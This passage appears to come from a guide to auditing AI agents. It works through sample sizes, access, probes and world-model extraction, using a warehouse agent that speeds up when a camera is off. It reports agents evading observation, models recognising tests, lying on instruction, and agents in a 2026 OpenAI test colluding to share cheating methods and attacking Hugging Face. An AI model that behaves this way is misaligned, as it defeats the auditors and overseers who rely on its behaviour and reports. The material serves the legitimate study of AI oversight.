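Whether this reply succeeds in a given audit depends mostly on whether the exceptions turn up at random, as random sampling assumes, or something selects them. Yao argues that capable systems will select them, because a system with bad aims searches for edge cases and so turns ordinary use into the worst case. Yao has a point, since an agent that prefers to act unobserved will look for situations the auditor hasn't checked. But the agent's computing power is limited too. It can't find an exception hidden from every feasible search, though if it has more computing power than the auditor, it may find some that the auditor missed. Someone who planted an exception doesn't need to search for it, just as someone who multiplied two primes to get N doesn't need to factor N. The worst-case results therefore matter most when the auditor has reason to distrust whoever built the system,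 and much less when the developer cooperates and opens the training records.

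## Choosing access, queries and compute

The warehouse auditor has a week and one simulator. Each test sends the agent towards aisle 4 twice, once with the camera on and once with it off. Each pair of runs takes 20 seconds, so the auditor can run about 30,000 pairs by keeping the simulator going nonstop all week.

### How many queries a claim takes

Let ε be the lowest rate of misbehaviour that the auditor wants to be able to catch, where misbehaviour means that the agent speeds up when the camera is off. If the agent does this in a fraction ε of pairs and the pairs are independent, each pair misses it with probability 1 − ε, and n pairs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. To see it at least once with 95 percent probability, the auditor needs

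(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

The 3 comes from ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0, and for small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε.

| Rate to catch | Pairs needed | Time on one simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.9 years |

Raising the probability to 99 percent takes 4.6/ε pairs instead, which is cheap compared with the cost of a lower ε.

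If a run of n pairs shows no misbehaviour, the auditor can rule out rates above 3/n with 95 percent confidence. That is, if the true rate were 3/n or more, a clean run would happen at most one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 3/n isn't necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. If the agent speeds up once in the 30,000 pairs, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or one in 6,300.

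All of this assumes that the auditor recognises the misbehaviour whenever it occurs. An automatic checker that misses half the cases doubles the number of pairs needed. One that raises a false alarm on one pair in a thousand produces 30 false alarms in the week, and somebody has to look at each.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test between two hypotheses. The auditor writes the requirement as a function g, and the system f complies when g(f) ≤ 0. In the warehouse, g(f) is the agent's true rate of misbehaviour minus the tolerated rate ε. One hypothesis is the presumption, which stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The paper compares this with the burden of proof in law.

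If the auditor presumes compliance, weak evidence favours the developer. A hundred clean pairs rule out only misbehaviour rates above 3 percent, yet the presumption stands, as it would if no pairs were tested. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the developer needs evidence to overturn that presumption and so has a reason to supply it. An auditor using the 3/ε rule starts from non-compliance. For example, 30,000 clean pairs reject the hypothesis that the agent misbehaves in at least one pair in 10,000, at the 5 percent level.

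The paper cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but don't say whether the auditor should presume that a tool complies. If the auditor does, an employer's best strategy is to hand over as little data as it can. The requirement may also be impossible to meet. A test can only reject its presumption, so if the tool is fair and the auditor presumes that it is, no amount of data will produce a significant result.

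The choice of test also affects honest developers. An agent that speeds up in one pair in 20,000, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 pairs without a sighting. To pass 95 percent of the time, its true rate would have to be about one in 600,000. The auditor can make the test fairer by allowing a few sightings, but this requires more pairs. Allowing three raises the number from 3/ε to about 7.8/ε.

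Testing several claims also takes more pairs. Suppose the auditor tests 20 cameras separately at the 5 percent level, and the agent's rate is right at the limit for each. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one camera is then 64 percent. To reduce it to 5 percent, the auditor has to test each camera at the 0.25 percent level, which takes 6/ε pairs per camera. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that reusing the same data for several audits also invalidates the basic guarantees, and that the problem is worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be.

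### When the queries are not independent

The simplest way to break the independence assumption is to repeat a query. An agent that acts without randomness gives the same response to the same input every time, so a thousand repetitions provide no more information than one. Similar queries also break the assumption, but less severely. Suppose the 30,000 pairs come from 300 simulated nights with 100 pairs each, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of pairs by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent pairs. A clean run then rules out only rates above about one in 900.

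Runs can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test of hacking skill at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and used it to share methods of cheating. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An evaluator who counted those runs as 1,200 independent observations would have greatly overstated the evidence.

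More queries do not help if they differ from what the agent will meet in use. The 3/ε rule bounds the rate of misbehaviour on nights like those the simulator produces. If real nights differ, or if the agent can recognise the simulator, the bound may not hold in use. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries to a black box gives a guarantee without additional assumptions. The auditor should state in the finding that the bound assumes the test pairs are independent draws from the nights the agent will work.

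For the same reason, the auditor can't apply the rule to a targeted search. Choosing each query based on earlier answers finds violations faster, but a search that finds none doesn't bound the rate in ordinary use, because the auditor didn't sample ordinary nights. The auditor can spend part of the week on random pairs and part on a targeted search, as long as the auditor reports the two counts separately in the finding.

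### What each resource buys

So far the only resource has been queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how the success of an audit changes when access, data and compute all vary together. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the attribute to audit, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's answers.
3. Design a *probe*, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and estimates the attribute. (The word usually means a network or simpler classifier that reads internal activations, but here it also covers one that reads only outputs.)
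4. Define the resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that reach the same score.

If one curve runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can substitute one for the other. If a curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't improve the audit. Only a researcher who has every level of access and knows the true answers can carry out the procedure, so it is a way to plan audits rather than to conduct them. The scores are lower bounds, because some other method might do better with the same resources.

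Goyal and colleagues applied the procedure to three tasks:

| Task | Systems audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far apart a classifier's average predictions are for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect a developer who reports the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
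| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | 1,186 to 30,000 parameters |

The researchers gave access to a network's hidden layers (those between its input and output) starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times, with eight random redraws of the audit data or models and eight random starts of the probe for each redraw. Only the redraws are independent samples of the audit, so counting all 64 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals for lie detection 2.1 times too narrow at the median.

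**Fairness.** Access mattered least when the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small benefit from internal access makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees.

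**Substituted responses.** A dishonest developer could answer the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In the experiment, the substituted response came from a nearby input on which the classifier gave the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The researchers measured detection by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters the probe had. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. Detection stopped improving at about 100 queries per model.

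Matching confidence made the task hard. When the researchers simply took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the substitutes lay close to the classifier's decision boundary, and nearly all of them could be identified from the raw score alone. An auditor with slightly more than black-box access can therefore easily catch a careless cheat, but a careful one will get past an auditor who sees only predictions.

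**Lies.** The transcripts came from an existing dataset, Liars' Bench. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer on a statement that it otherwise gets right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. With the largest probes, the average AUROC over the four models was:

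| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also the other five | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scores slightly higher (0.92) than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score is 0.98. The 0.90 score relies on grey-box access to word probabilities, and an auditor who gets only text scores 0.86. Nearly all the benefit of the hidden layers comes from the one closest to the output.

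These averages hide large differences between models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 transcripts, the reply text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Mistral is also the only model where more data could replace a hidden layer, as 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.86) did about as well as 100 with a hidden layer (0.85). An auditor who used results from Gemma to decide how much access to request could easily ask for too little on Mistral.

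A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, almost always did as well as the best neural probe.

The high scores apply only to the kind of lie in the training data. The researchers also tested the probes on models that denied knowing an answer when the user had harmful intent, picked a different multiple-choice answer for such a user, or misdescribed their own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies. On the multiple-choice lies, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

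More training data and access sometimes made the probe worse at detecting new kinds of lie. When the probe had access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered its AUROC on these lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. On Llama's multiple-choice lies, AUROC fell from 0.57 when the probe used word probabilities to 0.49 when it used every layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe was fitting details peculiar to lying on instruction. Larger probes helped here, but only by 0.03. An auditor who trains a detector on staged camera failures should therefore hold out some failures of a different kind and report the detector's score on those.

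### What "compute" leaves out

Goyal and colleagues measure compute by the number of parameters, or weights, in the probe. The probe accounts for a small part of the resources an auditor uses. Running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model over their 5,432 main transcripts took 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on high-end cards, while fitting a probe at one level of access took about 23 seconds on a single card. The parameter count excludes the compute needed to run the audited model, which grows with the number of queries. It also excludes the resources needed to train that model further, search for inputs that make it fail, and read long transcripts.

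The finding that compute helps little with lie detection therefore means only that a bigger detector helps little. An auditor may still need computing power. In the warehouse, the 30,000 simulated pairs use up the whole week, but the study would count them as data rather than compute.

### The dispute over access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and recommends that auditors justify any further access by the needs of the particular test. Queries reveal little about how the developer built the system, and the same test works on systems with different designs. Training data alone is weaker evidence than query results, since the same data can produce models that behave quite differently. The paper acknowledges that black-box tests miss some things, including the developer's intentions.

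Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access leaves blind spots too large for a rigorous audit. With the weights, an auditor can calculate a *gradient*, which shows how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. Many black-box attacks need a large number of queries just to estimate it. An auditor who can train the model further may also bring out abilities that safety training has only suppressed. In studies that Casper and colleagues cite, further training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid safety training. A developer who knows the black-box tests can also correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

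Developers resist giving auditors deeper access mainly because of trade secrets, security and personal data. The concern is reasonable, because even ordinary query access lets outsiders infer features of a model, extract training data or train a rival on its answers. To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues propose that developers grant de facto white-box access, or that auditors first write their analyses on a mock model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which already bind financial auditors, would address the remaining risks. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, because some combinations of internal numbers would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights.

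Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the audit. If a developer refuses to show activations, an auditor measuring a fairness gap can ask for more queries instead and lose almost nothing. To detect lies like those in the training data, the auditor could ask for the activations of a single layer near the output, a much smaller request than asking for the weights. But no number of queries can replace access when the auditor suspects that the developer is substituting responses. This fits the hardness results, in which the difficult case is also a developer the auditor can't trust.

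The study doesn't settle the dispute, though. It found diminishing returns from seeing more hidden layers, which was the highest level of access it tested. Much of Casper and colleagues' case depends on gradients, further training and access to the training data, which the study didn't test.

### An investigation on the developer's terms

Auditors seldom have every option available to them. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance, including one that OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators could not consider whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training,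 or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report.

METR's access was unusually deep in some respects. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, but invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set after METR noted gaps. METR took no payment. It says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

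However, METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they couldn't place the same model in two situations that differed in one fact and compare its actions. Tests of behavioural knowledge depend on that comparison, and transcripts can supply it only if they happen to include a suitable pair of situations.

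People's time was a tighter limit than computing power. METR used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Three people had time to check only a small part of the agents' work, and the agents made errors that the team overlooked for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account.

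To estimate how complete its data were, METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the message board. By the 3/n rule, even if all 100 messages were traced, up to 3 percent of the activity could still be missing, so a sample of this size can't support a much stronger claim.

METR also says it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Even careful investigators can't avoid this pressure if they depend on companies to invite them in.

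### What the law gives outside evaluators

The law currently does little to change that dependence. The US federal government's AI testing centre, CAISI, works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues say the definition of such incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the duty to report. They also count a September 2026 California law on companion chatbots and children's safety among recent laws that require audits or similar assessments. The state's new scheme for independent verification organisations is voluntary.

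EU law goes further for some systems. The 2024 survey *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year and gives some researchers special access to data. The audits must protect confidential information. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before they go on the market, but in some cases the provider may do this itself instead of using an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body.

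The auditor's access has to come from a contract, because the warehouse agent is not an online platform and the insurer's auditor is not a notified body. The insurer is best placed to negotiate one before it issues the policy. It should ask for the right to run at least 30,000 test pairs on the version in use, access to the activations of one layer near the output, and permission to publish the audit's scope and a list of anything the developer refused to provide.

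## Testing knowledge through behaviour

The simplest way to test for behavioural knowledge is to use the matched pairs of situations that define it. An auditor who can set up these pairs needs only black-box access to the system.

### Matched pairs

Suppose the warehouse auditor runs 200 pairs of simulations, which takes a little over an hour. The two runs in each pair have the same orders, traffic and battery charge, but the aisle 4 camera is on in one and off in the other. The auditor records whether the agent drives through the aisle or goes round it. In 170 pairs the agent does the same thing both times. In 24 pairs it goes round only when the camera is off, and in 6 it goes round only when the camera is on.

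An agent that acts partly at random would produce some differences even if it had no information about the camera. Those differences would be equally likely to fall in either direction, like tosses of a fair coin. The *exact sign test* calculates how often 30 fair tosses would give a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6. If C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 pairs, the chance of 24 or more in the expected direction is

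[C(30, 24) + C(30, 25) + … + C(30, 30)] / 2³⁰ = 768,212 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.0007.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way gives 0.0014, so chance is a poor explanation.

The sign test leaves out the 170 unchanged pairs, but including them shows how small the effect is. Switching the camera off raises the share of runs in which the agent goes round the aisle by (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 14 points. If the right routes are through the aisle with the camera on and round it with the camera off, the agent got both right in only 12 percent of pairs. Reporting only the p-value of 0.0014 would make the agent look far better informed than it is.

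The sign test can also miss a real dependence. An agent that avoids unfilmed aisles when carrying a fragile load but seeks them out when it is late might produce a 15 to 15 split. To catch this, the auditor can run another 200 pairs with the camera on both times. If the routes differ in only 5 of those pairs, compared with 30 of the on/off pairs, the camera affects the route even though the split is even. If neither the agent nor the simulator has any randomness, the routes in an on/on pair are always identical, so a single on/off pair with different routes proves a dependence.

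### What the agent is responding to

The main error in matched-pair testing is to conclude that the agent is responding to a fact when it is responding to something correlated with it. Strictly speaking, a useful pair cannot differ only in whether the camera is on, because the agent can respond only to changes in what it receives. Switching the camera off might also darken the indicator lamp, dim a light on the same circuit, or stop a signal on the warehouse network, and the agent might be responding to any of these.

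The auditor can separate the cues by varying them independently. For the lamp, this takes four runs from each starting point instead of two. The results might look like this:

| Share of runs in which the agent goes round | Camera on | Camera off |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit | 12% | 12% |
| Lamp dark | 21% | 21% |

The original test compared only the top left cell with the bottom right one, and found the 9-point difference. The full table shows that the whole difference comes from the lamp. Whether this amounts to behavioural knowledge of the camera depends on how reliably the lamp indicates that the camera is running on real nights. If the bulb burns out once a year, the insurer should worry about the footage as much as before. But if only the simulator has a lamp, the result is no evidence about the agent in use. Auditors should therefore name the cue in the finding: "the agent goes round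 aisle 4 more often when the lamp is dark, whether or not the camera is running".

This works only for cues the auditor thinks of. A simulator may differ from the warehouse in hundreds of small ways, and some models can recognise a test from such differences. An auditor can reduce this risk by replaying recorded sensor data from real nights and changing as little of it as possible.

### Recovering a world model from choices

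A matched pair tests one fact that the auditor had in mind, but an agent's choices can in principle reveal much more. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals and watch its choices can reconstruct a *world model*, a description of how the environment changes in response to actions.

In the proof, the environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite set of states and a finite set of at least two actions. For every state s, action a and outcome s′, there is a fixed probability P that taking a in s leads to s′, regardless of earlier states and actions. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state and that every state can be reached from every other.

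A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has *depth* n. A goal can also offer a choice of sequences, in which case the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. The agent has *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time.

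The proof relies on goals that make the agent bet on how often something will happen. Suppose that when the agent turns into aisle 4, it finds another vehicle in the way with probability 0.3, and the auditor wants to know whether the agent's choices reflect this number. The auditor sets it this goal:

The system must first move forward or reverse, then enter aisle 4 fifty times. It succeeds if it moved forward first and finds the aisle blocked at most k times, or if it reversed first and finds the aisle blocked more than k times.

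The agent's first move commits it to one of the two bets. The number of blocked entries follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of winning each bet is easy to calculate:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 | reverse |
| 14 | 0.45 | 0.55 | reverse |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.43 | forward |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.05 | forward |

As k rises, the best possible agent switches from reversing to moving forward at k = 15. The auditor divides 15 by 50 to get 0.3. Only the first move matters, so the auditor does not have to watch any of the fifty trips.

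An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different point. With δ = 0.1, it may take the worse bet only if it is at least 90 percent as likely to succeed as the better one. The ratio is 81 percent at k = 14 and 76 percent at k = 15, so this agent must also switch at exactly 15. Even an agent with δ = 0.5 must switch at 14, 15 or 16, which puts the estimate between 0.28 and 0.32.

Richens and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all values of P, n and δ:

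error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each trip takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and entering the aisle and one for the outcome. The first move adds one more to the total, so fifty trips make a goal of depth n = 101. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.068 at n = 101 and 0.022 at n = 1001. The actual error can be far smaller, as the example shows.

The bound is least helpful for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the bound with n = 1001 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the event's probability. Camera failures may well be this rare, in which case an agent could treat them as impossible and still satisfy every assumption.

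### How many questions it takes

An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. Trying every k in turn takes up to 50 questions per probability with 50-trip goals, or 100,000 in all, and up to a million in all with 500-trip goals. A binary search, which starts with k in the middle and halves the remaining range after each answer, takes about 6 questions per probability for 50 trips and 9 for 500, or about 12,000 and 18,000 in all. At one second per question, 18,000 questions take five hours.

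Real environments, however, have many more states. Thirty cameras have about a billion on/off patterns, which with 5 actions gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ transition probabilities. That is too many for the auditor to recover a complete world model, but the auditor can still ask about the few transitions that matter to the client, which takes six to nine questions each.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, and trained ten agents on each amount. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included these:

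| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well when the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for auditors, who will rarely test an agent that is good at everything.

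The limit on accuracy seems to have come from the agents' own estimates. After 10,000 random steps, an agent has tried each combination of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the 0.031 in the table. The procedure therefore probably recovered the agents' beliefs almost perfectly, including the mistaken ones. Although it used only the agents' choices, these agents had built an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment doesn't show that extraction works as well on agents trained without such a model.

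### Agents that look one step ahead

The method does not work on *myopic* agents, which pursue only outcomes that must occur immediately after their first action. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect myopic agent place no limits on any transition probability. For example, if every action has the same chance of leading to the goal, any choice is optimal whether that chance is 1 percent or 99 percent, so an auditor cannot infer the chance from the choice.

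A preference between two actions shows which is at least as likely to succeed, but not how likely either is. An auditor who tests only single decisions can therefore learn that the agent prefers aisle 5 to aisle 4 without learning how often it expects either to be blocked. The bets work because counting outcomes over many trips turns a preference into a number.

### Random agents, hidden states and shorter goals

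*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. The limit is necessary for this kind of goal because an agent that tosses a coin between two bets always has at least half the better bet's chance of success, so it can achieve δ = ½ without knowing anything. When δ is below ½, the auditor looks for the value of k at which the agent's more likely choice switches from one bet to the other.

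The guarantee is weaker for agents that act with some randomness than for those that don't. In the aisle 4 example, the error bound rises from 0.068 to 0.113 with 50 trips, and from 0.022 to 0.029 with 500. The auditor also needs to know the probability of each first move. An auditor with grey-box access may be able to read these probabilities directly, but one with black-box access has to estimate them by repeating each question, and needs about 100 repetitions to tell a 60–40 preference from an even one.

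The method demands less of the agent if it uses simpler goals. Written out in full, the bet "at most 15 out of 50" is a choice between trillions of possible sequences of blocked and clear entries, but Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives, much like those in the earlier experiment, are enough. For example, the agent might bet either that aisle 4 will be blocked on the next entry or that it will be clear on the next m entries in a row. If P = 0.3, three clear entries in a row (0.34) are more likely than one blocked entry, but four in a row (0.24) are less likely. An agent that bets on the clear entries when m = 3 but on the blocked entry when m = 4 therefore behaves as if P lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

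For agents without randomness, the error with such goals shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n in the general bound. The number of goals the agent must be good at grows exponentially with depth, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original theorem. But precise answers require long runs, and the chance of fifty clear entries in a row is about two in a hundred million. Even the best agent would almost never achieve such a goal, so an auditor could not check by experiment whether an agent is competent at it.

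Cifuentes also proves the result for environments that the agent can only partly observe, and notes the odd consequence that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually enter aisle 4 fifty times, perhaps without being able to tell that it has. Only the first bet requires any knowledge. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing the true probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

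### Using the method in an audit

Matched pairs are a better test than the extraction method of whether the agent can tell that the camera is off tonight, which is what the insurer wants to know. The extraction method shows what the agent knows about how often cameras fail or what usually happens after some action. An agent could know that the aisle 4 camera fails on one night in a hundred without knowing whether it has failed tonight.

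Even for general questions about the environment, the method needs a capable agent that accepts new goals. The warehouse agent takes delivery orders, and nobody has trained it to bet on blocked aisles, so its first move given such a goal may not reflect what it knows. Measuring δ is also difficult, because δ compares the agent with the best possible one, and the auditor has to know the transition probabilities already to calculate the best possible result. That is acceptable if the auditor only wants to check whether the agent knows them too.

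The agent also has to cooperate. If it switched its bet at k = 25 instead of 15, the auditor would record a probability of 0.5, and the list of first moves would not reveal the deception. The auditor can expose bad bets by letting some of them run to the end, since an agent that bets on "more than 20" will win only about one time in 20. But this takes fifty trips per bet, and the auditor still can't tell from many lost bets whether the agent is hiding knowledge or lacks it.

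Suppose instead that the agent wrongly believes that aisle 4 is blocked half the time. Because δ measures success in the real environment, this agent counts as less competent, and the theorem implies nothing about its beliefs. Richens and colleagues say that they want to recover the true dynamics, not the agent's subjective model. They note that the same procedure recovers the subjective model if we assume instead that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. An auditor who assumes this has already granted that the agent has a world model, which may be the point in dispute.

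The method can also miss knowledge. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its choices fail the competence assumption. Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows, and cite the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. In an audit report, a successful extraction therefore supports a claim of behavioural knowledge, but does not prove that the agent could state the fact or reason from it.

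Auditors can test an agent's knowledge more directly if they have access to its *Q-values*, the estimates of how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Many agents trained by trial and error store these. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) search for the world model that makes an agent's Q-values consistent with one another. In a maze with one goal, a Q-value reveals little more than how far an action leaves the agent from that goal, and many places may be equally far away. With several goals, the distances together narrow down where each action leads. In three versions of a small maze, 1 goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly when each action had a predictable outcome, 4 when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could also be teleported.

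The same paper studied a simulated robot arm trained on only four goals, all about position. The researchers extracted its world model and trained new policies entirely inside that model to reach particular speeds. These policies did nearly as well as possible in the original simulation, so the arm's Q-values contained information about speed even though its training had never rewarded it for reaching particular speeds. Letcher and colleagues describe the extracted model as one possible subjective belief of the agent, which is closer to what an auditor usually wants. But the auditor needs the Q-values as well as the actions, and many systems, including most language models, don't have Q-values.

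An auditor who has inferred an agent's beliefs may want to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent, and derives bounds on its behaviour in untested environments. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what an auditor can predict from behavioural data alone. The warehouse auditor therefore cannot be certain, from 200 pairs in aisle 4, how the agent will drive in a building with a different layout.

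### Good scores and incoherent maps

Although Richens and colleagues show that broad competence requires an accurate world model, a system can succeed at one narrow task without one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. An auditor who checked only whether the next move was legal would conclude that the program understood the game.

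To avoid this mistake, Vafa and colleagues test longer sequences of moves in two ways. A *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that distinguish those states.

They applied the tests to transformers trained to predict turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides, one from shortest routes with random changes in street lengths, and one from random walks. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones.

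| Training data | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Varied shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

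(Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that it finds.)

All three models perform almost perfectly on the next turn and on ordinary routes, but the models trained on shortest routes fail badly after a few detours. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, and that occasional errors did not explain the result.

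Language models of the time showed the same pattern. In a seating puzzle with three people, the state is the set of arrangements that fit the statements so far, which is the set of possible worlds in the first definition of knowledge. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted different further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open. Its behaviour differed even though, by the possible-worlds definition, it knew the same things in both cases.

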